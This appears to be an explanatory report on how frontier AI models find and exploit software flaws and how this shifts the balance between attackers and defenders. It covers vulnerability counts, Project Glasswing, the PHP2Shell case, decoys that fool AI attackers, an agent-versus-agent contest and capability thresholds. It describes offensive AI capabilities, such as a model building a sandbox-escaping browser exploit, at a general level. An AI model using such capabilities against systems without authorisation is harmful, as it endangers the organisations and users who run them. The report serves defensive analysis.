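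Vendors often release patches on a fixed schedule. Microsoft issues them monthly and Oracle quarterly, so a patch that a model drafts in an hour may wait weeks for release. Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what changed.

The last step, installation, depends on every organisation that runs the software. The Debian Project, which maintains the code that Justicz examined, has issued a patch, but an affected server remains exposed until its owner installs it. OpenAI's researchers now advise assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on any system without the latest patches effectively has an administrator's account. Some of the affected software runs in places where updates are awkward. In a test by the industrial security firm Dragos on a mock power plant, an OpenAI model found two zero-days in software for managing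 protective relays, which trip circuit breakers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

### Candidates, confirmed flaws and fixes

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, teams built automated systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software. The organisers had planted the flaws, so they could count the ones that every team missed. The systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, or about four in five of those they found.

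Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so the figures from 2026 are counts of flaws found, with no way to tell what share of the total they represent. A high count may mean that the search was thorough or that the code had many flaws.

The first big programme of 2026 was Project Glasswing. On 7 April Anthropic gave a selected group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software, and said that it would not make the model generally available. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access at launch. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over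 15 countries. Anthropic reported that within a month its partners had identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, most of which they had not yet disclosed.

In mid-October, OpenAI used several groups of agents to scan the Linux kernel. One group picked out the 7% of the code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. A second group found 2,308 candidate vulnerabilities in that code in 12 hours. Other agents then reproduced 1,724 of them inside isolated virtual machines and built 1,169 exploits that give an ordinary user "root", the administrator's full control. Some of these exploits relied on the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per vulnerability. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had found 166 on the same system, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find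 and fix security flaws*.

Far fewer flaws were repaired. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, kernel developers had patched 61 of the 948, were preparing patches for 43 and were reporting or discussing 299 in public. TechRadar treats these as flaws that others had already found, in which case OpenAI's scan contributed little to the 61 repairs. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown and that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Headlines that described the model as "patching" nearly a thousand flaws were therefore referring to draft patches.

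The model behind the scan, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security work and released to a few vetted customers on 5 November. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had helped Mozilla find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. OpenAI then also used GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox and found 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. Either the earlier searches missed these flaws or they entered the code later, so if one model finds no flaws, that is poor evidence that the next will find none.

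| Effort | Candidates | Confirmed flaws | Repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Cyber Challenge (planted flaws) | | 77% found | 61% patched |
| OpenAI's Linux scan | 2,308 | 1,724 reproduced, of which 948 distinct flaws gave root | 61 of the 948 patched after ten days |
| OpenAI's Firefox search | | 81 rated high severity by Mozilla | Fixes released for many |

Companies' own figures on how many flaws they fixed need a similar check. According to TestingCatalog, OpenAI said in June that people had marked more than 70,000 Codex Security findings as fixed and that software had automatically detected over 500,000 as fixed, a count that depends on the software being right.

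### Did access to the model make the difference?

These counts come mostly from the companies that make the models, and they don't measure what defenders would have found anyway. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tried to estimate this for Project Glasswing. He collected about 177,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all from the CVE List, the international register that gives each flaw an identifier. He compared the 13 named Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms in the six months before the launch and the six months after it.

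He needed a comparison group because the 13 firms might have disclosed more flaws in 2026 even without Mythos. Public models were improving, for example, and Anthropic had chosen some of the world's largest software makers. Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese firms from its models, so no Chinese firm could join Glasswing at any point. In simplified form, the main equation is:

log(1 + disclosures) = firm effect + month effect + β × (1 if a Glasswing firm with access, otherwise 0)

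The firm effect absorbs lasting differences in size, and the month effect absorbs changes that affect all firms. The coefficient β then measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew. It is 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.2, their disclosures rose by roughly 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The Glasswing firms had averaged 29 disclosures a month each before the launch, so each disclosed about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times the earlier level.

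The estimate is right only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no effect when he repeated the analysis with a launch date one year earlier, and leaving out any single Glasswing firm did not change the result much. He also found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules, a change that would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. The firms did not seem to be clearing a backlog either, because the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

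The comparison is still awkward because the Chinese firms are much smaller, have their own AI tools and must report flaws to their government within two days. Compared with only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the rise is about 90%. Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, changes almost nothing because they contribute just ten vulnerabilities. A comparison with 26 large firms from outside China gives a rise of only about 40%, with weaker statistical evidence. That comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months.

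Some of the rise at the Glasswing firms may come from models other than Mythos. eWeek lists Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the companies working with OpenAI's restricted cyber models, which Chinese firms also could not use. The Glasswing firms' own teams found about 32 published flaws a month per firm, up from 4, but this accounts for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, and access to Mythos doesn't obviously explain that.

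Those outsiders are mostly independent researchers, whom software makers pay for valid reports through "bug bounty" programmes. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. It seems that they moved to code where they did not have to compete with Mythos, and newcomers supplied most of the extra outside reports to the Glasswing firms. The change is small for any one person, at about one fewer flaw every two years in Glasswing code for researchers who had done more than half of their work on it. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

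### Repairs and attacks after the launch

More discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who write the fixes, so Mosk looked for a slowdown in fixing flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. The Glasswing firms fixed these flaws about as fast as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, also kept up, shipping fixes in a median of one day. But even before they had access, the Glasswing firms had fixed only 28% of the flaws reported through the programme within 90 days.

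These measures also leave out flaws that nobody has disclosed. His estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, whereas Anthropic's partners said they had found over 10,000 serious flaws in a month. The difference may be a queue of flaws that have been found but not yet disclosed, which public data can't show.

The finding most favourable to defenders is that attackers exploited a smaller share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities after the launch, relative to the Chinese firms. The share exploited within a month of publication was 1.4% before the launch, and the relative fall was 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", partly because he has only 13 treated firms. The data on Chinese products are also limited. Evidence of exploitation takes a median of 175 days to emerge for these products, whereas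 for the Glasswing firms it typically appears by the day of publication.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. Suppose a group of firms publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them. If the firms then find and publish another 1,000 that no attacker was using, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.7%, but attackers are still exploiting 14. This is close to what happened. Compared with large firms outside China, the Glasswing firms saw no measurable change in the number of exploited vulnerabilities or in the number of zero-days that attackers were already using. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, but they do rule out a doubling.

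There is no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers, at least within three months. There is also no proof yet that Mythos deprived attackers of flaws they would have used. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those three months, so any such benefit should appear later.

In October, Google's threat intelligence group reported a less reassuring trend. Monthly vulnerability disclosures had more than doubled since the start of 2026, and the number of exploited vulnerabilities had risen similarly, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. Both findings could be true if attackers concentrated on software from companies other than the 13 firms.

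The study's most important limit is that Mosk observes when a maker issues a fix but has no data on whether anyone installs it. A firm could double its disclosures, fix every flaw on time and still leave the customers slowest to install updates worse off, because attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw on machines that don't have it. The hacking attempts that followed the PHP disclosures in October came after the fixes were published but before everyone had installed them.

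### The burden on maintainers

Apple and Microsoft can assign more staff when reports increase, but many open-source projects that other software depends on have only a few maintainers, often volunteers. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, according to daily.dev's summary of an InfoQ article. Kernel maintainers also said the reports now described real flaws rather than AI-generated noise. Better reports can mean more work, because maintainers have to act on them instead of discarding them. If each took two hours, OpenAI's 948 Linux findings would take one person about a year.

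SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reports that by June OpenAI said its models were finding flaws faster than defenders could fix them. That month OpenAI launched Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits to repair open-source software. According to The Hacker News (2026), its engineers validate findings and work with each project on patches and tests, so that maintainers don't have to do all of it themselves. For the October scan, OpenAI's researchers reviewed every exploit and patch before sending it. They sent the most serious ones first, as the kernel community had suggested.

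AI companies have also committed money, though much of it isn't for maintainers. For Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits fund more searching but not the people needed to read the results. OpenAI's $1 billion grant programme is for frontline defenders and organisations with limited resources, such as government bodies and providers of essential services, according to The Tribune. Fernholz questions whether the effort matches the urgency OpenAI describes, noting that the Linux scan cost $1.2 million while the company spent about $6 million on tokens for a famous problem in fluid dynamics.

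The Linux developers may be catching up. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". But the kernel has many paid contributors and the attention of large technology companies, so it is a poor guide to how a project with two volunteers will manage.

### Detection, response and decoys

Defenders also have to notice intruders who get in through unrepaired flaws. Monitoring software raises an alert when it detects something unusual, such as a login at 3 a.m. from a new country, and most alerts are harmless. Sorting the few that matter from the rest is called triage. A model can read an alert, look up what else the account has done and either dismiss the alert or pass it to an analyst with a summary.

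Suppose a company gets 10,000 security alerts a day, ten of them from a real intrusion, and a model passes on 95% of the real alerts and 1% of the harmless ones. Analysts then see about 110 alerts instead of 10,000, and nine or ten of those are real. One missed alert matters little if the intruder sets off several others. But if the model doesn't detect a particular technique, it may filter out every alert that the technique causes, and no analyst will see them.

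OpenAI lists incident detection, response and investigation among the uses of the models it gives to approved defenders, according to The Hacker News. This list does not show how often the models are right. Security teams do need help with this work. Philippa Cogswell of Palo Alto Networks told The Straits Times that security staff face record levels of burnout because they must make critical decisions quickly with incomplete evidence.

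Response is harder to delegate to a model than triage. A defender who suspects an intrusion may lock an account or disconnect a machine, and every minute of delay helps a fast attacker. But an automatic system that disconnects the wrong machine can shut down a factory or a hospital ward, so an organisation has to decide in advance which actions a model may take without human approval.

Decoys avoid much of the sorting. A defender plants something that no employee has any reason to open, such as a file of fake login details, so an alert that someone has opened it probably means an intruder. The security firm Horizon3 reported in June that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Some models fell for them over 90% of the time. Snehal Antani, the firm's chief executive, attributes this to the models' training on public security data, which leads them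 to target the things that such material describes, like exposed passwords. Their training includes much less about what real company networks look like from the inside.

If each decoy independently had a 78.5% chance of catching an AI attacker, only about 1% of AI attackers would get past three decoys, compared with 25% of human attackers. Real decoys aren't independent, because an attacker who recognises one will probably recognise others like it. Horizon3 also sells security products, and Antani's claim that good decoys can make AI attackers "completely obsolete" goes well beyond his firm's result. He concedes that a capable attacker may see through the deception, and advises organisations to keep patching and limiting access.

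The result may not last, either. Antani expects models' gullibility to become the busiest area of security research within two years, and attackers can also read that research. The 21 models also predate GPT-6 Astra, which hardly improved on its predecessor at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests. This suggests that decoys may still have worked in September, but Irregular's published scores don't separate decoys from other ways of catching an intruder.

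Horizon3's main business addresses the gap left by Mosk's data. With permission, its software attacks a customer's network to look for a way in, then attacks again after the customer has made repairs to check that they worked. An organisation that does this regularly can find out which of its machines are still missing a fix, whatever its records show.

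## Who gains: the offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, given their costs, speed and skill. Frontier models have helped both sides, so the balance depends on which side can use them better. Attackers probably gain more at first, especially against organisations that are slow to install patches. But some forecasts are more confident than the evidence justifies, and there are good objections to each step of the usual argument that attackers have the advantage.

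### The argument that AI favours attackers

The argument usually starts from the fact that an attacker needs only one way in. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds that the most capable models are expensive to run for long periods. If a thorough search costs $1,000 per program, a company with 5,000 programs needs $5 million to search them all, whereas an attacker can pick five and spend $5,000.

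A defender can still catch the intruder at each later step. If each of 20 steps carries a 10% chance of detection, the intruder will complete all 20 unnoticed only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An AI attacker's odds are worse, because models tend to fall for decoys. But detection only helps if the defender reacts before the intruder has finished, and AI attackers are fast.

Failed attempts are also cheap. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker who can try thousands of targets makes a profit even if most attempts fail. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed. If a human team charges $20,000 per attempt, each success has to bring in $2 million to cover the cost. If a model makes the same attempt for $200, each success has to bring in only $20,000, and far more organisations have that much to lose.

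Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes the end of "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees used to face little risk of an expert intrusion, even with weak defences, because the few people capable of one had more valuable targets. Irregular points out that a model can change this by speeding up the steps that used to need a rare specialist, even if it can't run the whole attack.

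A failed attempt may still reveal an attacker's methods or lose them an account with a model provider. Defenders can also reduce what attackers gain from each attempt. If breaking into one machine gives access to nothing else, the attacker has to break in again to get any further. Irregular expects these structural measures to add up, with each layer making the next attempt less worthwhile.

An attacker's success is also easy to check, because the command either runs on the victim's machine or doesn't, so a model can keep trying variations until one works. No single test can confirm that a system keeps every attacker out, and defenders' repairs must leave everything else working. CNAS adds that unreliable models hurt defenders more, because an attacker who doesn't care about collateral damage loses little when a model makes a mistake.

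Defenders can test a repair as an attacker would, by running an exploit against their own system before and after the fix, which is roughly what Zhuo and colleagues recommend. Defenders also know their own network, and the National Academies think this could become a lasting advantage that attackers would struggle to copy. The advantage is smaller for open-source software, because attackers can search the code just as easily.

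Repairing security flaws takes coordination between people and must not interrupt important services. The National Academies expect AI to speed up an attacker's work, such as finding flaws and deceiving employees, more easily than a defender's work of confirming alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches.

Defenders benefit because a flaw they remove stays removed, and attackers have to find another. Suppose developers add ten flaws a month to a program and defenders remove 5% of the existing flaws each month. The total will settle at 200, but if better models let defenders remove 50% a month, it will settle at 20. This is the best reason to expect defenders to do better in the long run, though it applies only to the latest version of the program, and anyone still running an old version has all the old flaws.

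### A race to find one flaw

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much depends on repair time. Take a single flaw that nobody knows about yet. Attackers find it at a rate of a per month and defenders at a rate of d per month, and once defenders have found it, the repair takes T months. Defenders win if they find the flaw first and attackers don't find it during the repair. The chance of finding it first is d/(a + d), and the chance of getting through the repair is e^(−aT), so:

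chance of repair before attackers find the flaw = d/(a + d) × e^(−aT)

If a is 0.02 and d is 0.05, attackers working alone would take 50 months on average to find a flaw, and defenders working alone would take 20. With a repair time of one month, attackers win 30% of the time. The table compares this with a case where AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws.

| Case | a | d | T (months) | Attackers find the flaw before its repair | Average time attackers can use it (months) |
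| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 | 30% | 6.0 |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 42% | 0.9 |
| Repair is ten times faster too | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30% | 0.6 |

When both sides search ten times faster, defenders are still as likely as before to find the flaw first. But repair still takes a month, and attackers can search ten times as much in that time, so their chance of winning rises from 30% to 42%. To bring it back to 30%, either repair would also have to become ten times faster or defenders would have to search about 24 times faster than at the start.

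The last column is more favourable to defenders. It gives the average time for which attackers know about an unrepaired flaw, counting zero for flaws they never find. At the starting rates, attackers who find a flaw first can use it for an average of 21 months before defenders find and repair it, compared with three months at the faster rates. So attackers find flaws first more often but have less time to use each one. That leaves a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years worse off, but makes little difference to a criminal who can encrypt a thousand companies' files in a weekend.

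Faster repair also has a limit, because defenders can't repair a flaw they haven't found. Even if repairs were instant, attackers would find the flaw first 29% of the time at these rates.

### From disclosure to attack

In the model, the attackers' rate is constant, but in practice the rate jumps when someone publishes the flaw and attackers can study the patch. If attackers then take three days on average to reach a given unpatched server, an organisation that takes a day to install the fix has a 28% chance of being too late, and one that takes a week has a 90% chance.

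Attackers have targeted some recent flaws less than three days after disclosure. On 3 December 2025 developers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites, and Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports attempts to exploit it within hours. F5's *CVE-2026-63030 and CVE-2026-60137 wp2shell captured exploit payload* describes active exploitation of two WordPress flaws since their disclosure on 17 July 2026.

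A flaw in cPanel, a control panel that many web hosts use, shows how much a few hours can matter. According to rfxn's *cPanel SessionScribe field notes week 1*, a working exploit appeared on 29 April 2026, the day the flaw was disclosed, and attacks became widespread within hours. Attackers made the same first attempts on servers whose owners had put defences in place before then, but got no further.

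Those attackers weren't the first. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that a hosting company had seen attempts on 23 February, about 64 days before any warning or patch. In terms of the race model, the original attackers had won before defenders knew about the flaw. Disclosure then gave every other attacker the same knowledge, but it also gave defenders their first chance to respond. Secrecy would have protected only the organisations that the original attackers didn't want to target.

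Old flaws also remain useful to attackers. A WordPress plugin flaw published in October 2024 was still among the leading threats at least eight months later, according to F5's *CVE-2024-44000 LiteSpeed Cache account takeover ranks in June's top threats*.

These are all prominent flaws that attackers had good reason to exploit quickly, so they are a poor guide to the average flaw. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited very few of the Glasswing firms' flaws soon after publication. Defenders would have a much easier job if they could predict which flaws attackers would choose.

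### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, security firms disclosed PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. These flaws are a good test of the argument because AI helped to find them, defenders apparently knew about them first, and the software runs on millions of servers.

The delay began well before AI was involved. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* reports that in 2024 a developer under contract to the PHP Foundation noticed a sign of the underlying problem, which lies in how PHP handles running out of memory. Nobody had shown how to exploit it, so the security team put clearer problems first. The possible fixes also risked breaking existing programs, and the team, which tried to decide by consensus, could not agree on one. The foundation has since called the delay a "structural failure" and is changing its procedures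 to allow majority votes.

The security company Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and on 11 August reported a way to take control of a server through the same weakness. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another route 13 days later. Researchers had used AI tools, including Claude Mythos, though people chose where to look and judged the results. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told WIRED that the bug had been no use to an attacker, "at least, not a human one".

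Slow repairs are much riskier once the search for flaws gets faster. At the rates used above, a two-year delay gives attackers a 38% chance of finding a flaw at the old speed and a 99% chance at the new one. The near-simultaneous reports also suggest that the race model underestimates the risk to defenders, because it treats the two sides' discoveries as independent. When several teams with similar tools find the same flaw within two weeks, an attacker with such a tool may find it soon after.

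After the August reports, PHP's maintainers took 71 days to release a fix. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* describes how OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections in that time and brought in government agencies. Cloudflare turned on filters for its customers about nine hours before the public announcement. These filters block known forms of the attack before they reach the server, so they can protect sites whose owners haven't yet installed the fix.

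But each extra participant could also leak the secret. The maintainers had planned to release the fix on 22 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how a forum post, a screenshot of an exploit tool and a security firm's public confirmation broke the agreed silence, leading the project to bring the release forward by a day. According to @IT, Calif also published a video of the attack by mistake, and Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, distributed repaired software before the official release. Attackers could study that software before most users could install the fix.

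Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts on 17 October, four days before disclosure. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands within an hour of it and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

Very few attacks seem to have worked. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that on 22 October officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful attack. An attacker needed to know the exact version and build of PHP on the server, and a standard protection that shuffles the contents of memory made attacks harder. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the following week, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit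 critical PHP flaws in the wild*, although some of the public evidence came from decoy servers that researchers had made easy to attack.

The most serious claim comes from the security firm Dream, which says Chinese attackers broke into 25 servers, some belonging to organisations linked to the US government, through firewalls with outdated software. The attackers needed both the PHP flaw and a Linux flaw that had been public since May, so fixing either one would have broken that chain. With both, they gained lasting control of a firewall in under 15 minutes and entered one victim's internal network within hours, which left defenders very little time to interrupt the attack.

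Other claims have not held up. Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks withdrew its earlier statement linking an attack on a European government body to the PHP flaws. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins and quoted experts who thought the threat had been overblown. The experts may be right, but investigators often confirm break-ins weeks or months after they happen.

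The flaws disrupted defenders even where no attacker got in. The NCSC advised organisations that couldn't install the patch to take their systems offline, and 32 British government services went offline, mostly as a precaution. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its own advice about the flaws. Checking the repair was also hard. Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 told ITPro that version numbers were unreliable and that outside scans could miss vulnerable systems or flag repaired ones.

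The case supports the claim that defenders can search first, but it also shows how much of that lead they can lose through slow decisions and leaks. It doesn't show that AI gave attackers an advantage, because the mass break-ins many people feared had not appeared by mid-November.

### A contest between attacking and defending agents

Most of this argument concerns costs and incentives, and few researchers have tested attack and defence against each other. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025.

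The two teams in a match received identical Linux machines with security flaws. A defending agent had full administrator access to its own team's machine, while an attacking agent had only the network address of the other team's machine. The agents had 15 minutes. The platform awarded points for capturing hidden files and for keeping services running, so a team that switched everything off to defend itself would miss out on points.

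| Outcome | Teams (of 46) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacking agent gained a foothold | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defending agent repaired a flaw and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| As above, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded more often than attackers when repairing one flaw counted as success, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019). When defenders also had to keep services running, their success rate fell by more than half and no longer differed significantly from the attackers' rate.

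Balassone and colleagues interpret this as near-parity and say it challenges the idea that AI inherently favours attackers. With only 46 teams, the study could easily miss a real difference. By the strictest measure of defence, the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 4 percentage points for defenders to one of about 30 points for attackers. The comparison also depends on what counts as winning, because a foothold is only the start of an attack and repairing one flaw may leave others open. Only one team went on from a foothold to take full control of its opponent's machine.

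Twelve matches ended in draws. Of the 11 wins, only three came from capturing files, and services that had stopped working decided the other eight. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something. This supports the claim that defence is harder because defenders have to keep everything running.

The study has other limits. The model is now old, the researchers sometimes had to steer the agents, and 15 minutes may be too short for an attack with several stages. The two lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper recommends that software to defenders.

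Above all, the contest left out the delays that matter most in the race model. A defending agent could change its machine immediately, without waiting for a supplier, a test schedule or a manager's approval, so T was in effect close to zero. The result is some evidence about the relative skill of attacking and defending agents in 2025, but it doesn't show whether organisations repair their systems fast enough. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding realistic delays to future contests.

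### Expert judgements of the balance

CNAS wrote in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them do more and respond to attacks in real time. It warned that this might change if models became too expensive to run across a whole network, if their unreliability continued to hurt defenders more than attackers, or if AI could carry out entire attacks without people. To show how relying on human labour limits attackers, CNAS cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, in which cyberattacks played a smaller part than many experts had predicted. Sophisticated attacks take months to plan, which makes them hard to coordinate with an army. Two months after the report, Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, and in November 2026 models solved Zero Energy without human guidance, so attacks carried out entirely by AI are much closer than when CNAS wrote.

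*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether AI had appeared only in research, in a few real cases or in wide use at each stage of attack and defence. It concluded that AI had influenced attack more than defence and would probably benefit attackers more in the short term. The difference was clearest in attacks on people, such as phishing and deepfakes, which criminals already carried out on a large scale. Most AI attacks on software were still research demonstrations, and defenders made little use of AI to sort and repair flaws. These last two findings are now out of date, since attackers have used agents in real intrusions and defenders use models to draft patches for Linux.

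In 2026, the National Academies also expected attackers to gain in the near term. In the longer term, they think defenders could catch up with attackers or overtake them if testing, repair and monitoring become a continuous process that draws on an up-to-date picture of the whole system. They expect this to require investment and coordination. They say there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs in attack or defence, and their assessment offers no formal findings or recommendations.

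These positions are closer than they look. CNAS was describing the past when it said AI had helped defenders, whereas Guo and colleagues and the National Academies were forecasting the next few years. All three think the outcome depends on what defenders do. They still disagree about how long the attackers' advantage will last, and nobody has data that could settle the question.

Forecasts of a near-term advantage for attackers are reasonable, but they rest mostly on arguments about the structure of the problem. The best data on defence come from Mosk's study of Project Glasswing, which found more disclosures and no slowdown in repairs at 13 very large firms. That is encouraging, but a defender's advantage should appear first at firms like these.

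### Why the balance differs between organisations

Even if attackers and defenders have the same models everywhere, their chances may differ greatly from place to place because repair times vary so much. At the faster search rates in the table above, attackers find the flaw in time in 30% of cases if repair takes three days, 42% if it takes a month, 61% if it takes three months and 100% if nobody repairs it.

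Large technology firms are in the best position because they can search their own code before releasing it, change their own servers quickly and get early access to restricted models. For example, OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the French hosting company repaired the PHP flaws in all 15 versions it offers, across 5,000 servers. OVHcloud wrote its own fixes for eight of those versions because the PHP project had provided none. Large technology firms are also the most valuable targets, but they had to plan for expert attackers long before AI made such attacks cheaper.

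A hospital usually has much less control over T. It may depend on a supplier to update the software in a scanner, and a wrong repair could be as harmful as an attack. Balassone and colleagues note that hospitals' slow patching is a standard example in arguments that attackers have the advantage. Better models for finding flaws do little for a hospital that already knows of more flaws than it can schedule repairs for. It would gain more from a filter that blocks attacks on a flaw until it is repaired, or from keeping the scanner off the network that handles email.

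Small firms lose the most when attackers are no longer scarce, because they were relying on that scarcity without knowing it. How they fare depends largely on who runs their systems. Owners of websites on shared hosting could not install the PHP fix themselves and had to wait for their provider. OVHcloud applied the fix to more than 6 million websites without their owners doing anything. Cloudflare's filters also covered customers on its free plan. A small firm with a competent provider may therefore be safer than a somewhat larger one that runs its own server with nobody to maintain it.

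Many such servers run old software, a problem that better models don't solve. At the time of the disclosure, 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The project made an exception and published minimal fixes for three of those versions, but an owner who hasn't updated a server for four years may not notice the fixes.

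Legacy industrial systems are in the worst position. Some of their software has no maintainer left, and a plant may have been built to run the same equipment for decades. Obscurity used to partly protect these systems. An expert needed a long time to work out how to attack an unusual controller, and few victims used the same model, so attackers concentrated on common software. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce that initial effort and bring niche and barely maintained systems within reach. America's National Security Agency advised owners of unsupported PHP servers to replace them, or to switch them off until they had adequate protection. A water company can't easily do either with the controller that runs its pumps. If nobody is going to repair the controller, the company gains very little by finding its flaws first, so it has to stop attackers from reaching the controller at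 all.

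## Restricting access to dangerous capabilities

Developers can influence the offence-defence balance because they decide who gets the strongest models first. Defenders who get a model months before attackers have anything like it can use the time to find and repair flaws. A developer that keeps a model's weights, the parameters that training produces, on its own servers can also refuse requests, monitor accounts and withdraw the model. It gives up this control if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then run and modify a copy.

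### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards before it continues to develop or release a model. Writing the threshold down early helps because a company with a finished model and close competitors has strong reasons to decide that the model is safe.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

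- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A model could meet the first condition and still be poor at running an operation, for example because defenders easily notice it.

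On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, after further tests, it declared Astra its first Critical model.

Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, though its training data may have inflated that result. On OpenAI's own version, Astra found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account administrator privileges.

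This evidence mostly concerns the first condition, and OpenAI's explanation of the rating closely follows that condition's wording. The published examples cover one browser and one operating system, so the claim that Astra can do this to "many" critical systems depends on OpenAI's judgement. Irregular found that Astra failed against fully hardened targets, which is evidence that it does not meet the second condition, though AISI later thought the Zero Energy result supported the rating. With evidence this mixed, a rating that is too strict would probably do less harm than one that is too lenient, because OpenAI can loosen access later but cannot undo an attack.

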